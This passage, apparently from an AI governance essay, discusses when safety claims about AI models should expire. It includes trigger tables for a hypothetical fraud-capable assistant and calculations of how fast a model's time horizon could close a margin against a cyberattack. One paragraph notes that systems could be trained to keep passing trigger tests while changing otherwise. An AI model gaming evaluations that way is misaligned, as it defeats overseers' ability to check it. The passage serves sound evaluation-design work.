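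| Users will at most double Willow's success rate | Anyone persuades more than 4% of volunteers | Repeat the elicitation with the new method |
| Fraud with Willow costs more than it earns | The cost of a successful fraud falls by half | Recalculate the date on which fraud would pay |
| Willow cannot make phone calls | A customer asks to connect it to a telephone service | Test it with the service before allowing the connection |
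| Banks block 90% of fraudulent payments | The share falls below 85% | Strengthen the filter and reassess the harm |

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague legal terms such as "substantial modification" with three types of trigger. A large change in capability, including a new dangerous ability, would lead to a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour would require the company to update its documentation. A change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool, would require the company only to disclose the change within a fixed period.

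The different consequences matter because a company may need to repair a dangerous filter the same day, and requiring a full evaluation for every repair would give it a reason to delay. Companies could get around the proposal by training their systems to keep passing the tests that act as triggers while changing in other ways. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly.

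Triggers work only for changes that someone notices. An expiry date also covers unnoticed changes, because the developer has to renew the claim even if nothing seems wrong. The Oxford Martin Initiative recommends that evaluators report how long they expect a result to remain valid. After the expiry date, the old test no longer gives enough reason to believe the claim, though it may still be true. The developer of a hosted model could then restrict access until it has renewed the claim. If the weights have been released, the expiry can prompt a warning to defenders, but the developer cannot regain control of the model.

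### How long a fourfold margin lasts

Suppose a developer claims that no available model can carry out a particular cyberattack. The attack would take skilled people 108 hours, and the best available model has a 50% time horizon of 27 hours. The attack is four times as long as the model's horizon. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, so the margin lasts:

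> 3.6 months × log₂(4) = 3.6 × 2 = 7.2 months

The horizon would reach 54 hours after 3.6 months and 108 hours after 7.2 months. Each further doubling of the starting margin adds only another 3.6 months:

| Starting margin | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months, the average for 2019 to early 2025 | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7 months | 1.8 months |
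| 4 times | 7.2 months | 14 months | 3.6 months |
| 16 times | 14.4 months | 28 months | 7.2 months |

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. The last column shows the result if progress became twice as fast. This is plausible, since METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently begun improving about twice as fast as before, measured on a different scale.

It also assumes that the evaluator knows the starting horizon. When Cotra discussed the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, its 95% confidence interval extended to 66 hours. An evaluator who relied on the 12-hour figure would have judged a 48-hour attack to be four times as long as the model's horizon, though the true horizon might already have exceeded 48 hours. A cautious evaluator would measure the margin from the top of the interval.

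The success rate that counts as "can" matters even more. Seven months is how long it would take a model to reach a 50% success rate, but an attacker may accept a lower one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results implied a success rate of about 20% on tasks four times as long as its horizon. If the new model's success rate falls in the same way as tasks get longer, it could already complete the attack in one attempt out of five, and five independent attempts would probably include at least one success. On the same curve, a task would have to be 19 times as long as the horizon for the success rate to fall to 5%. Keeping it below 5% for the full 7.2 months would require a starting margin of 76.

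Better use of the same model shortens the period too. If a new scaffold doubled the model's horizon the day after the test, the fourfold margin would shrink to twofold and the claim would last only 3.6 months. The period would also shorten if a company released a stronger model it had already built, so the developer should count from the best model likely to become available, not just the best one on sale.

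The margin could also last longer. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and an attack on a live company may involve surprises that defeat an agent even if its measured time horizon is long enough. Defenders might also repair the weakness, which would make the attack harder. The 7.2 months therefore helps set a date for checking the claim, but it does not predict when the attack will happen.

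Evaluators have to start before that date. METR's assessment of Anthropic took more than eleven weeks, or about two and a half months. If a new test of the cyberattack took as long, the evaluator would have to start in the fifth month to finish before the margin ran out.

### Whether anyone can afford to keep testing

The strongest practical objection to expiry dates is that constant re-testing costs too much. Repeating METR's assessment every 7.2 months would take the equivalent of almost one person working full time. A leading AI company can easily afford that, but it would be hard to find enough qualified evaluators for every company, and the estimate excludes the company's own staff time. Trials with volunteers and tests by experts in dangerous fields cost much more. A small business that uses an AI assistant could not repeat such work after every update.

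But some changes require repeating only part of the evaluation. If the banks' blocking rate falls, Willow's developer needs to recalculate the harm but does not have to measure persuasion again. If the model changes, the developer can start with an inexpensive set of private prompts and test volunteers only if the results differ. Businesses that use the same product could share the cost of tests if the developer told them which version they were using.

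This only partly answers the objection. Cheap tests can miss new abilities, and someone eventually has to pay for the expensive ones. A developer could instead accept a larger safety margin, give the model fewer tools or serve only verified customers. These measures reduce how often the claim needs a full review, but they also make the product less useful. If neither the tests nor the restrictions are feasible, the developer should make a claim that covers a shorter period.
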